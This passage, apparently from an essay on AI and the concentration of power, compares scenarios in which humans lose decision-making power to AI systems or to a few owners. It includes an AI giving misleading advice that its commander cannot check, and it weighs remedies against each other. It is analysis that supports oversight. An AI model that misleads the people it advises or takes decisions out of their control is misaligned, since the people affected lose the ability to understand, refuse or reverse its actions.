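- If AI systems decide everything, all people lose the power to change the large decisions, and they lose it to AI systems. They may keep a great deal of power over their own daily lives.
- If one person commands, everyone else loses the power to influence or resist her. They lose it to her, not to her AI systems.
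- With ten thousand owners, nearly everyone loses this power to them, though each owner can still lose a vote.
- If the commander can't check misleading advice, everyone else has lost power to a ruler who doesn't really rule, and she has lost the power to make informed decisions to her AI systems.

Figures on who owns AI companies can help show whether a few people rule, but not whether power is passing to AI systems. To find that out, researchers would have to check whether owners can still understand, refuse and reverse what their systems propose.

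The remedies also differ, and can work against each other. Putting a single government in charge of all advanced AI might make the systems easier to keep under control, but it would bring the world closer to rule by one person. Giving many companies access to the same systems would make a coup harder, but it would also increase the competitive pressure on each one to stop checking what its systems do.
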